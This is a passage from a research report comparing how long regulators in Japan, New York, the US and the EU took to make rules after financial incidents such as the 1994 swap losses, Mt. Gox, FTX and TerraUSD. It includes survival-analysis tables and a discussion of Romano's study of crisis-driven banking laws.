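The 1994 column measures how long the market went without these rules after its first large public losses. It overstates how slowly regulators dealt with that harm, because clearing would not have helped P&G or Gibson, whose problem was that they did not understand what their contracts were worth. The rule that best fits their case requires swap dealers to disclose risks and give customers daily valuations. Bankers Trust had to do much of this within eight months of P&G's loss, under its agreement with the Federal Reserve. The CFTC's version for all swap dealers was in force by mid-2013, about 19 years after the loss. So a regulator could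 bind one firm quickly after a scandal without changing the rules for the rest of the industry.

The 14.8-year delay is counted from an early warning in 1998, and political opposition caused a large part of it. Some delay was unavoidable, because the CFTC would have needed years of further work before it could require clearing. But for almost ten of those years, from December 2000 to July 2010, the law prevented regulators from starting that work.

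The 2008 column measures how quickly governments acted once they agreed that they had to. Congress took 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank, and the CFTC and the firms it regulated took another 32 months to reach the first clearing date. Counting from 2008 gives the fairest comparison with the flash crash rules, because the AIG rescue involved the danger that clearing and margin were meant to reduce. It also gives the shortest delays, so a forecaster who used only those would miss the 14 years in which large losses and official warnings had not been enough to make governments act.

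## Crypto exchanges and stablecoins in four jurisdictions

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, collapsed in February 2014. It had customers in many countries, so regulators around the world learned of the failure on the same day. New York had binding rules for crypto exchanges 16 months later, and Japan had them after 37 months. The European Union took almost 11 years, and the US Congress still hasn't passed a law on crypto exchanges.

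A crypto-asset, or token, is a unit of value on a digital ledger that many computers keep jointly. Bitcoin is the oldest and best known. A crypto exchange is a business where people buy and sell tokens. It usually also holds its customers' money and tokens, a job that brokers and banks do in stock markets. In a token sale, a developer raises money by selling new tokens, often before the project they are meant to pay for exists. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed value, normally one US dollar. Most issuers promise to hold a dollar of safe assets for every token and to buy tokens back for a dollar each.

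The balance a customer sees on an exchange's website is only an entry in the company's own records. An exchange that owes its customers 100 bitcoins but holds only 60 can keep operating for years, as long as they never ask for more than 60 at once. A shortage caused by theft, fraud or bad bookkeeping can stay hidden from outsiders until a rush of withdrawals exposes it.

### Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox stopped customers from withdrawing bitcoins on 7 February 2014 and filed for bankruptcy protection on 28 February. It said that about 850,000 bitcoins, worth nearly half a billion dollars, were missing, and that 750,000 of them belonged to customers. Three weeks later it found 200,000 of them in an old digital wallet.

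Mt. Gox's bankruptcy filing is the best point from which to measure how quickly regulators responded. Thieves had stolen from smaller exchanges before, and from Mt. Gox itself in 2011, but those thefts drew little attention beyond the few people who then used bitcoin.

The cause of Mt. Gox's bankruptcy took years to establish. While Japan was writing its rules, the law firm Greenberg Traurig attributed the bankruptcy to the operator's misappropriation of customers' assets. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted the chief executive, Mark Karpelès, of embezzlement but convicted him of falsifying records. In 2023 US prosecutors unsealed charges against two Russians over the theft of about 647,000 bitcoins from the exchange, beginning in 2011. Regulators did not need to know the cause before acting, because an auditor who compared the exchange's holdings with its debts to customers would have found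 the shortage.

### Japan

Japan had no law on virtual currencies when Mt. Gox failed, as the lawyers Totsuka, Kawai and Hayashi explained. The governing party at first preferred self-regulation, and the exchanges founded an industry association later in 2014. In 2015 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, urged countries to license or register exchanges. IFLR's *Virtual currencies* gives both the Task Force's reports and the weaknesses that Mt. Gox exposed as reasons for the Japanese law. Without the Task Force, Japan might have responded more slowly or differently.

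The government submitted a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 4 March 2016, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2016). The Diet passed it on 25 May, so the bill was in parliament for less than three of the 27 months between the bankruptcy and the vote. It amended the law on the proceeds of crime and the Payment Services Act, which already covered prepaid cards and money transfers.

Exchanges now had to register with the Financial Services Agency, the national regulator. The agency could refuse applicants whose finances or internal systems were too weak, according to Nishimura & Asahi (2016). Exchanges also had to keep customers' money and tokens separate from their own, have an outside accountant check this every year, explain the risks to customers and verify their identities. The minimum capital was only 10 million yen, about $90,000.

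The law applied from 1 April 2017. Six months later the agency had registered 11 exchanges and was still examining 19 applications, according to its *Details of Screening for New Registration Application* (2017). Existing exchanges could keep serving customers while they waited for a decision.

Coincheck was one of those waiting. On 26 January 2018 thieves stole about 523 million NEM tokens from it, worth roughly $530 million. Coincheck had kept them all in a "hot wallet", which is connected to the internet, although it could have kept most of them offline, out of reach of remote thieves. The loss was larger in dollars than Mt. Gox's, but Coincheck repaid about 260,000 customers from its own funds within two months. Monex, an online broker, then bought the company.

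The regulator ordered Coincheck to improve its systems three days after the theft. It could do so because the 2016 law also covered firms with pending applications. It then inspected other exchanges and suspended several. But in September 2018 thieves took about $60 million from Zaif, which the regulator had fully registered, so the problem was not limited to firms with pending applications.

In March 2019 the agency announced a second bill, to amend the Payment Services Act and the main securities law, according to Morrison & Foerster's *FSA Proposes Bill to Amend Japanese Laws Regulating Cryptocurrency-Related Businesses* (2019). The Diet passed it on 31 May, and it took effect on 1 May 2020, 27 months after the Coincheck theft. Exchanges must keep at least 95 per cent of customers' tokens offline. They must match the rest with tokens of their own, also held offline, so that they can replace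 any that are stolen. They must place customers' money in trust, and customers have first claim on their tokens if the exchange fails.

Japan adopted rules that dealt directly with theft only after two incidents. The first law mostly covered who could run an exchange and whether criminals could use one, and it left much of the detail of safekeeping to the companies.

### New York

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state, had begun examining the bitcoin industry before Mt. Gox failed. In August 2013 it sent subpoenas to 22 companies and investors involved with bitcoin. It held two days of hearings in January 2014, a month before the bankruptcy. The failure then gave the superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, a vivid example to support this work.

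Lawsky published a draft licensing rule in July 2014 and received more than 3,700 comments. He published a revised draft in February 2015 and announced the final rule, known as the BitLicense, on 3 June. It took effect on 24 June, and companies already in business had 45 days to apply for a licence. The final rule came 16 months after Mt. Gox collapsed and 22 months after the subpoenas. The department used its existing powers, so it did not need the state legislature to pass a new law.

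The BitLicense covers companies that hold, transmit, exchange or issue virtual currency for customers in New York. A licensed company must hold all the tokens it owes to customers and may not lend or spend them. It must have enough capital to satisfy the state's Department of Financial Services, keep a bond or trust account in dollars, run a cybersecurity programme under a named officer, submit audited accounts and get approval for new products. These requirements go further than Japan's first law and took effect almost two years earlier.

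Several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers in August 2015 because they thought the rule too expensive and intrusive. The department was also slow to decide on applications. It had granted only four BitLicenses by the end of 2017, and Coinbase, the largest US exchange, did not get one until January of that year. Critics saw the small number of licences as proof that the rule had driven business away. The rule did drive business away, but some of the companies that stayed out later failed.

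### Federal agencies and their existing powers

The first US federal rule on crypto exchanges came before the first disaster, the failure of Mt. Gox in February 2014. In March 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, announced that exchanges were money transmitters under existing law, so they had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Two months later, federal agents seized about $5 million from US accounts connected with Mt. Gox because it had not registered. But registration did not protect customers, because the bureau's job was to trace where money came from, and it did not check whether exchanges still held it.

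The SEC's involvement began with The DAO, an investment fund meant to run on computer code and its investors' votes. The fund raised about $150 million in a token sale in 2016, and that June an attacker used a flaw in the code to divert about a third of the money. In July 2017 the SEC published a report finding that The DAO's tokens were securities, so the sale should have followed securities law, but the agency did not bring charges.

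The report applied the *Howey* test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case. A Florida company had sold plots in its orange groves to people who did not intend to grow oranges, then tended the trees and shared out the profits. The Court held that this was an "investment contract", a kind of security, because the buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from the efforts of others. Someone who buys a new token hoping that its developers will make it valuable is in much the same position.

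For the next seven years the SEC applied this test mainly through lawsuits, according to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). Critics called this "regulation by enforcement", because companies had to infer the rules from the cases. The CFTC treated bitcoin as a commodity. That let it punish fraud and manipulation in bitcoin trading, but it could not license an ordinary bitcoin exchange or inspect its accounts.

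### TerraUSD and FTX

The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022. Its issuer, Terraform Labs, did not keep a dollar in reserve for each token. Instead, holders could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, a second token that Terraform's system created on demand. If TerraUSD slipped to 95 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for Luna and sell the Luna for a dollar. These purchases normally pushed the price back up.

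This worked only while people wanted Luna. When Luna traded at $80, swapping one TerraUSD created an eightieth of a Luna. At 10 cents, it created ten Luna, and selling those pushed the price down further. TerraUSD lost its link to the dollar for good on 9 May, and within days the supply of Luna rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion. The two tokens together lost about $40 billion in value.

FTX, a large exchange with its headquarters in the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, spend customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw, FTX was about $8 billion short. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried within five weeks under decades-old fraud laws, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The missing assets had gone to a different place from Mt. Gox's, but FTX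 had the same weakness that Mt. Gox had revealed almost nine years before. It held customers' assets, and no regulator with power over the main exchange had checked that they were still there.

### The GENIUS Act

Congress dealt with stablecoins first. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025, 38 months after TerraUSD collapsed. Under the act, only approved issuers may issue a payment stablecoin in the United States. They must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each dollar of tokens, redeem tokens on request and publish what their reserves contain every month. They may not pay interest to holders.

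The main US stablecoin rule did not yet bind anyone in early December 2026. Congress told agencies to write the detailed rules by July 2026, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the other agencies missed that deadline, according to The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026). The OCC published its proposal in February and its final rule in October. The final rule covers reserves, redemption, audits, capital and supervision, and takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

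The Act starts to apply on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after the final rules, whichever comes first (Cooley, *OCC Proposes Rule Establishing Regulatory Framework for Issuing Stablecoins*, 2026). Since 120 days from October falls in February, the January date applies. Agencies therefore can't postpone the Act indefinitely by missing their deadlines, as they could with much of Dodd-Frank, but they can still leave its rules incomplete. The October rule did not include the OCC's rules on money laundering and sanctions, which were proposed separately in June 2026. Exchanges can also keep selling stablecoins from issuers who don't qualify until July 2028.

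The Act is an indirect response to TerraUSD. It regulates coins that have reserves, and it orders the Treasury to study coins that depend on another token from the same issuer, the design that failed. Congress probably passed it mainly because stablecoins with reserves had become a large business whose issuers wanted a federal licence.

### The market-structure bill

No comparable law exists for exchanges. The House of Representatives passed a bill in May 2024 that would have divided oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. A successor, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, passed the House in July 2025. It was more than 600 pages long by the time it reached a vote in the Senate.

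The Clarity Act would also split oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, giving most of it to the CFTC. Opponents argue that the industry prefers the CFTC because it is much smaller and that the bill has too few safeguards, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Supporters include the companies it would regulate. Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, told NPR that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight. Crypto companies also have reason to want a statute because the SEC's treatment of them has changed with each recent president.

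On 15 September 2026 the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate by 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed to advance. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, its leading Republican supporter, later accused Democrats of rejecting protections for customers' funds. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) notes that senators had voted only on whether to take up the bill, not on its individual provisions.

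The bill dies unless the Senate passes it by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass by the deadline. House Democrats are reportedly discussing a broader bill of their own for the next Congress.

The federal case is therefore still open. For an exchange that deals only in tokens that are not securities, it is right-censored at 12 years and nine months from Mt. Gox, or just over four years from FTX. Unlike the SEC's abandonment of its ban on flash orders, September's vote should not count as the end of the case, because both parties say they want a law.

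Meanwhile the SEC is using its existing powers. In March 2026 it issued an interpretation, with guidance from the CFTC, that sorts crypto-assets into five categories and explains when securities law applies to them. In August it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which Morrison & Foerster's *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) calls its first tailored regime for crypto offerings. Under the proposal, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and other issuers up to $75 million a year. An issuer could also certify that it had finished the work it promised buyers, after which its token would no longer count as part of an investment contract. The proposal had not taken effect when Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) summarised it. The rules would mostly loosen existing duties, and because they cover the sale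 of tokens, they would not close the gap that Mt. Gox and FTX exposed.

### Did securities law already apply?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, argued that most crypto tokens were securities and that any platform trading them had to register under laws from the 1930s. On this view, US rules for crypto exchanges predate Mt. Gox by 80 years, and the only delay was in enforcing them. In July 2017 the SEC found that tokens could be securities, but it did not sue Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange until June 2023, almost six years later.

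The courts gave this view considerable support. In 2020 a judge stopped the messaging company Telegram from issuing tokens it had sold for $1.7 billion, and Telegram returned $1.2 billion to investors. Another judge ruled in 2023 that Terraform had sold unregistered securities. In March 2024 a third judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead.

The industry replied that nobody could tell which tokens securities law covered. In July 2023 a New York judge found that Ripple, a payments company, had broken the law when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold the same token anonymously on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, another judge of the same court rejected that distinction in the case against Terraform. Coinbase had petitioned the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for crypto. The SEC refused in December 2023, and in January 2025 a federal appeals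 court ordered it to explain its refusal properly.

Companies also complained that they could not comply even if they wanted to. A registered stock exchange may list only registered securities and has to deal with the public through brokers. Few tokens were registered, so an exchange that followed the rules would have had little to trade. The current SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, has called the old approach an attempt to fit a "square peg in a round hole", according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”* (2026). The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, a month after Gensler left.

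Gensler's view is persuasive for many token sales, where buyers were plainly betting on the developers' work, but much weaker for exchanges. He agreed that bitcoin was not a security, and Mt. Gox traded only bitcoin. If Mt. Gox had been an American company that registered with the Treasury and committed no fraud, no federal agency could have required it to keep its customers' bitcoins separate from its own. The delay there is in making the rule, which is Congress's responsibility. With token sales, the delay is mostly in enforcing the duty to register, and the SEC's retreat since 2025 means that firms now have less to comply with than in 2023.

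### The European Union

In December 2013, before Mt. Gox failed, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, warned consumers that they could lose their money if an exchange collapsed. In July 2014 it recommended that the EU write rules for virtual currencies and that banks avoid them in the meantime. The EU's first binding rule for exchanges required them to register and check customers' identities. Like the US response in 2013, it dealt with money laundering. Member states had to put it into national law by January 2020, almost six years after Mt. Gox failed.

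The announcement of Libra, a stablecoin planned by Facebook and 27 partners, persuaded the EU to do more. The companies presented it on 18 June 2019 and planned to back it with reserves in several currencies. Facebook's services had more than two billion users, so officials feared that a private currency could spread across Europe within months and weaken central banks' control. In September the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that France could not allow Libra's development on European soil. In December the member states and the European Commission declared that no global stablecoin should start until they had dealt with its risks.

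The Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) on 24 September 2020, 15 months after Facebook announced Libra. Libra gave the work urgency but was not its only cause, since the EU's securities and banking authorities had reported in January 2019 that much of the crypto market lay outside EU law. Libra never launched, and its backers sold what remained of the project in January 2022. It harmed nobody, so it does not count as an incident under the definitions used for the other cases.

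EU legislators agreed on the main terms of MiCA on 30 June 2022, seven weeks after TerraUSD collapsed and more than four months before FTX did. They signed it on 31 May 2023. The rules for stablecoins applied from 30 June 2024 and those for exchanges and other services from 30 December 2024.

MiCA requires stablecoin issuers to hold reserves and redeem tokens on request, which rules out TerraUSD's design. Another rule was clearly written with Libra in mind. If people use a stablecoin that isn't tied to an EU currency for more than a million payments a day, worth more than €200 million in total, within one currency area, its issuer must stop issuing it. Exchanges need authorisation from one member state, which then lets them serve the whole EU. Exchanges that hold customers' tokens must keep them separate from their own and compensate customers for losses that are the exchange's fault, up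 to the tokens' market value.

Companies already operating legally under national law could continue without authorisation until 1 July 2026, unless their country set an earlier date. The Netherlands allowed six months and France the full 18. Customers in Amsterdam could therefore have MiCA's protection a year before customers of the same kind of exchange in Paris, even though a regulation is meant to apply across the EU at once.

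### The delays

The table gives the delay in months before each rule first applied, counted from 28 February 2014 for Mt. Gox, 26 January 2018 for Coincheck, 9 May 2022 for TerraUSD and 11 November 2022 for FTX. Where no rule had applied by 5 December 2026, the delay is counted to that date.

| Rule | Adopted | First applied | From Mt. Gox | From the nearest incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York BitLicense | 3 June 2015 | 24 June 2015 | 16 | 16 (Mt. Gox) |
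| Japan, registration of exchanges | 25 May 2016 | 1 April 2017 | 37 | 37 (Mt. Gox) |
| Japan, offline storage and trusts | 31 May 2019 | 1 May 2020 | 74 | 27 (Coincheck) |
| Japan, stablecoins | 3 June 2022 | 1 June 2023 | 111 | 13 (TerraUSD) |
| EU, stablecoins | 31 May 2023 | 30 June 2024 | 124 | 26 (TerraUSD) |
| EU, exchanges | 31 May 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 130 | 26 (FTX) |
| US federal, stablecoins (GENIUS Act) | 18 July 2025 | due 18 January 2027 | 155 | 56 (TerraUSD) |
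| US federal, exchanges | none | none | over 153 | over 48 (FTX) |

The EU responded more slowly than Japan did after Coincheck, although the last column shows them as about equally quick. MiCA was already a formal proposal when TerraUSD and FTX failed, so neither failure started the process. Measured from Libra's announcement, which gave the process urgency, the EU took 60 months for stablecoins and 66 for exchanges. Japan's 13 months for stablecoins is also misleading, because the government had sent the bill to the Diet in March 2022, two months before TerraUSD collapsed.

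For exchanges, the column that starts with Mt. Gox is more informative, since it uses the same starting event for all four jurisdictions. That is a little unfair to the EU and the United States, where regulators could reasonably have seen the collapse of a Japanese company as Japan's problem. Bitcoin was also tiny in 2014, when all the bitcoins in existence were worth about $7 billion, less than many individual companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

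### Did early rules protect anyone?

FTX's failure allows an unusually direct test, because customers of the same corporate group were covered by different rules. FTX had entered Japan by buying a registered exchange, which it renamed FTX Japan and used to serve Japanese customers. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Financial Services Agency ordered FTX Japan to stop trading and keep its assets in the country. The company had stored customers' tokens offline and put their money in trust, as the 2020 rules required. Its lawyers concluded that these assets belonged to the customers and were not available to FTX's creditors. Withdrawals resumed on 21 February 2023, 102 days after the filing.

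Customers of FTX's main international exchange waited until February 2025 for the first payments, which went to people with small claims. They received dollars, based on November 2022 prices. A customer who had held one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and got roughly $20,000 with interest, at a time when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. Customers of FTX Japan could withdraw the bitcoin itself.

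New Yorkers could not open accounts with FTX US, FTX's American business, because it had no licence in the state. The CFTC supervised LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, and LedgerX had to keep customers' property separate. It stayed solvent and was not part of FTX's bankruptcy filing, and FTX sold it in 2023.

Having a law was not enough to protect customers. The Bahamas passed a comprehensive crypto law in 2020, earlier than the EU or Congress, and FTX's local company had been registered under it since September 2021. The Bahamian regulator froze the company's assets only after customers could no longer withdraw their money. In Japan, Coincheck lost its customers' tokens ten months after the country's first crypto law took effect.

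New York's record is also mixed. Gemini, an exchange with a New York trust charter, offered customers interest on tokens that it passed to the lender Genesis. Genesis stopped withdrawals days after FTX failed, and about 230,000 Gemini customers lost access to their tokens. They got them back in 2024, after Gemini settled with the Department of Financial Services. Celsius, another crypto lender, had signed up more than 26,000 New Yorkers without the required BitLicense before it failed in July 2022, according to the state's attorney general.

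Theft has continued in Japan too. In May 2024 thieves took bitcoins worth about $300 million from DMM Bitcoin, a registered exchange. The exchange's parent group replaced all of them, then later closed the business and moved the customers' accounts to a competitor. Japan's rules seem to have done more to ensure that customers are repaid than to prevent theft.

FTX Japan was a small company, and the judgement of one set of bankruptcy lawyers helped its customers. But it is the clearest case in finance of customers in one country getting their property back because of a rule that other countries lacked. Japan's 2020 rule on offline storage and trusts, adopted only after the Coincheck theft, helped them most. For them, the relevant delay was therefore 74 months from Mt. Gox, twice the 37 months Japan took to start registering exchanges.

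## The delays compared, and what explains them

Trading, derivatives and crypto provide thirteen cases to compare. Each case is one jurisdiction's response to one problem, so Japan's and New York's responses to failed crypto exchanges count as separate cases.

The table gives two rules for each case. The first binding rule is the earliest one that was written for the firms concerned and applied after the incident, even if it dealt with only part of the problem. The main rule is the one that dealt most directly with the harm. In Japan, for example, the first binding rule required exchanges to register, and the main rule required them to store customers' tokens offline. The numbers in brackets are months since the incident.

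| Case | Early warning | Incident | First binding rule applied | Main rule applied | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share price swings | None identified | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Trading pauses, 11 June 2010 (1) | Price bands, 8 April 2013 (35) | Permanent since April 2019 |
| US order records | None identified | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Audit trail, 22 June 2020 (121) | Same | In use; SEC proposes to run it itself |
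| US brokers' order checks | None identified | Google trades, 30 September 2008 | Market Access Rule, 14 July 2011 (33) | Same | In force |
| US exchange systems | GAO, September 2004 | Facebook offering, 18 May 2012 | Regulation SCI, 3 November 2015 (42) | Same | In force; extension withdrawn in 2025 |
| US automated futures trading | None identified | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Risk principles, 12 July 2021 (134) | Regulation AT, never | Regulation AT withdrawn 25 June 2020 |
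| EU algorithmic trading | None identified | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | German act, 15 May 2013 (36) | MiFID II, 3 January 2018 (92) | In force |
| US swaps | None identified | P&G loss, 12 April 1994 | Clearing, 11 March 2013 (227) | Same | In force |
| EU swaps | None identified | P&G loss, 12 April 1994 | Clearing, 21 June 2016 (266) | Same | In force |
| New York crypto exchanges | Subpoenas, August 2013 | Mt. Gox, 28 February 2014 | BitLicense, 24 June 2015 (16) | Same | In force |
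| Japanese crypto exchanges | None identified | Mt. Gox, 28 February 2014 | Registration, 1 April 2017 (37) | Offline storage and trusts, 1 May 2020 (74) | In force |
| EU crypto exchanges | European Banking Authority, December 2013 | Mt. Gox, 28 February 2014 | Identity checks, January 2020 (70) | MiCA, 30 December 2024 (130) | In force |
| US federal crypto exchanges | None identified | Mt. Gox, 28 February 2014 | None (over 153) | None (over 153) | Bill stalled in the Senate |
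| US stablecoins | President's Working Group, November 2021 | TerraUSD, 9 May 2022 | None yet (55) | None yet (55) | GENIUS Act applies from 18 January 2027 |

Some of these choices are debatable. The swaps delay is measured from P&G's loss because it came first, so GAO's 1994 report and the CFTC's 1998 questions do not count as early warnings, although both preceded the AIG rescue by at least ten years. Swap dealers also had to register or report trades before they had to clear them, and measuring to those earlier requirements would shorten the two longest delays without changing the medians. The table omits the mid-1990s changes to bank capital and company accounting rules, which did not regulate the swaps market itself, and the Japanese and EU stablecoin rules, which legislators were already considering when TerraUSD collapsed.

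Early warnings did not reliably speed up regulation. New York's rule came 22 months after its warning, but Regulation SCI and the EU's main rule on crypto exchanges each came about 11 years after theirs.

### The median on two clocks

Eleven of the thirteen cases have a first binding rule, with delays of 1, 16, 33, 36, 37, 42, 70, 121, 134, 227 and 266 months. The median is 42 months, or three and a half years.

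The ten cases with a main rule that applies had delays of 16, 33, 35, 42, 74, 92, 121, 130, 227 and 266 months. The median is 83 months, or almost seven years.

The medians are far apart because regulators often start with a partial rule. The EU made crypto exchanges check customers' identities five years before it made them keep customers' tokens separate from their own. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a partial rule counts as a response.

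### Including the cases without a rule

Both medians leave out the three cases that have no main rule: US stablecoins after 55 months, US crypto exchanges after 153 months, and automated futures trading, where the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT after 121 months. The table includes them by using the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each one for as long as its history is known.

| Month | What happened | Cases in the count just before | Calculation | Share still without a main rule |
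|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | BitLicense applied | 13 | 12/13 | 92% |
| 33 | Market Access Rule applied | 12 | × 11/12 | 85% |
| 35 | Price bands applied | 11 | × 10/11 | 77% |
| 42 | Regulation SCI applied | 10 | × 9/10 | 69% |
| 55 | US stablecoins left the count | 9 | none | 69% |
| 74 | Japan's storage rule applied | 8 | × 7/8 | 61% |
| 92 | MiFID II applied | 7 | × 6/7 | 52% |
| 121 | Audit trail applied | 6 | × 5/6 | 43% |
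| 121 | Regulation AT left the count three days later | 5 | none | 43% |
| 130 | MiCA applied to exchanges | 4 | × 3/4 | 32% |
| 153 | US crypto exchanges left the count | 3 | none | 32% |
| 227 | US clearing applied | 2 | × 1/2 | 16% |
| 266 | EU clearing applied | 1 | × 0 | 0% |

The median delay for main rules is about ten years when unfinished cases are included, because the share still waiting first falls below half at 121 months. For finished cases alone, it is seven years. Including unfinished cases also raises the median for first binding rules, from 42 to 70 months. Six of the thirteen cases had a first rule by month 42, which left 54 per cent waiting. The stablecoin case left the count at month 55 without a rule, and one of the remaining six cases got its rule at month 70, which brought the share waiting down to 45 per cent.

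Regulation AT does not fit the method well because the CFTC decided against the rule. US stablecoins, by contrast, drop out of the count only because the observation period ends before the Act applies.

Treating Regulation AT as a case that will never be completed leaves the median at 121 months, but about 12 per cent of cases are then still incomplete after month 266, instead of none. Excluding it, as an average of completed rules would, lowers the median to 92 months.

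### How little thirteen cases can support

The median delay for main rules is 121 months, but a small change to the list of cases can shift it by years, because 52 per cent of cases were still waiting at month 92. If the GENIUS Act applies as planned on 18 January 2027, six weeks from now, US stablecoins will become a finished case with a delay of 56 months, and the median will fall to 92 months. Starting the clock for swaps at the AIG rescue instead of P&G's loss would also lower the median to 92 months.

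The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main-rule median is 42 to 227 months, or three and a half to 19 years, using Greenwood's formula, the usual way to estimate the error in a Kaplan-Meier curve. A common variant of the calculation gives no upper limit. The first interval is too narrow because it assumes the cases are independent. The thirteen cases come from only six incidents, and the flash crash and Mt. Gox account for four cases each.

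Simple counts are safer than the medians. A binding rule applied within a year of the incident in one of the thirteen cases and within two years in two. No plausible change to the starting dates would make a response within a year typical.

### Do crises produce laws?

There is evidence from a longer period on the narrower question of whether financial crises lead Congress to legislate. In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, the legal scholar Roberta Romano (2024) tested what she calls the iron law, the claim that Congress always legislates after a financial crisis, that these laws increase regulation, and that new rules are added to old ones.

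Romano started from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of important banking laws and kept 25 that dealt specifically with banking and were passed between 1927 and 2010. Economists identify three US banking crises in that period, in 1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10. Romano classed a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten laws met this test, two from the first crisis, six from the second and two from the third.

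She then used a runs test, which checks whether events in a sequence are more or less clustered than chance would produce. The crisis-driven laws were strongly clustered (z = −4.06), while the pattern of the other fifteen was consistent with chance (z = 0.65).

The result for the crisis-driven laws is weaker than it looks. A law could count as crisis-driven only if it fell in one of three short periods, so these laws would look clustered even if Congress had passed laws at random times.

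Romano's other test avoids this problem by including all 25 laws. It is a logit model, which estimates how the odds of an event change with circumstances:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × Crisis

Here p is the probability that Congress passes an important banking law in a given year, and Crisis is 1 during a crisis and the two years after it, and 0 otherwise. Romano estimated β₁ at 1.35, with a standard error of 0.54. The odds ratio is e^1.35, or about 3.9, so the odds of a new law were almost four times as high when Crisis was 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 11.

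Multiplying the odds of a law by 3.9 raises its probability by a smaller factor. If the chance of a law in an ordinary year were 20 per cent, the odds would be 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.9 gives odds of about 0.97, or a probability of 49 per cent, so the chance would be about two and a half times as high.

Romano chose a two-year window because a new majority may need time to take power, and because a Congress lasts two years and tends to pass more laws in its second. The runs tests gave the same results with a one-year window. A list of important laws compiled in hindsight may still favour laws that people remember because of a crisis.

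Romano's study does not measure speed. A law passed three years after a crisis would count as unrelated to it, so the method cannot detect a slow response. But a law from 1993 could count as a response to a crisis that began in 1984. Romano describes the results as an association, not proof that crises cause laws.

In the study, crisis-driven laws contained an average of 1,220 restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", compared with 339 in the others. Banking regulations also grew faster in the two years after a crisis-driven law than after other laws. The savings and loan crisis of 1984–91 was a partial exception, because regulation grew much less during it than during the other two crises.

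All three crises threatened the banking system. The iron law therefore fits the AIG rescue better than it fits Mt. Gox. Congress passed Dodd-Frank within 22 months of the rescue, whereas most voters never noticed Mt. Gox.

### Existing powers

The thirteen cases divide most clearly by whether regulators needed a new law. In six cases, an agency already had the power to make or approve the main rule, and four of those rules applied within 42 months. The other seven cases needed legislation, and the fastest main rule among them took 74 months. If the delay for swaps is measured from the AIG rescue, the fastest took 54 months, still longer than any of those four.

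Romano's data show that agencies can do a lot without Congress. Between 1961 and 1976 Congress passed only one important banking law, but the number of restrictive words in banking regulations grew by about 10 per cent a year.

Part of this difference may exist because agencies tend to have powers over familiar problems, which are easier to solve. Existing powers also don't explain why the audit trail took ten years, or why the CFTC gave up on Regulation AT.

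### Trading pauses and the audit trail

The trading pauses and the audit trail both followed the flash crash, and the SEC had authority over both, so neither the size of the harm nor the SEC's legal powers can explain why the pauses took 36 days and the audit trail ten years. Lawsuits can't explain it either, because the court case over the audit trail's costs began after brokers had started to report. A change of government didn't stop the project, because SEC chairs appointed by presidents of both parties kept it going.

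The remaining explanations are that the exchanges already knew how to pause trading and wanted to. Their support continued when they replaced the pauses with price bands. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the exchanges and FINRA unanimously backed making the bands permanent, and all three comment letters were in favor. BlackRock, Vanguard and Citadel Securities were among the firms that signed one of the letters.

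The exchanges could also correct the bands after introducing them. They amended the plan twice before it started and fourteen more times before the proposal to make it permanent, and they extended the trial six times. For example, after share prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015 and the bands caused repeated halts, the exchanges changed how trading reopens after a pause.

An audit trail is harder to improve in this way, because a partly built one cannot track an order from one market to another. The data also kept growing. The median number of options quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, according to the SEC.

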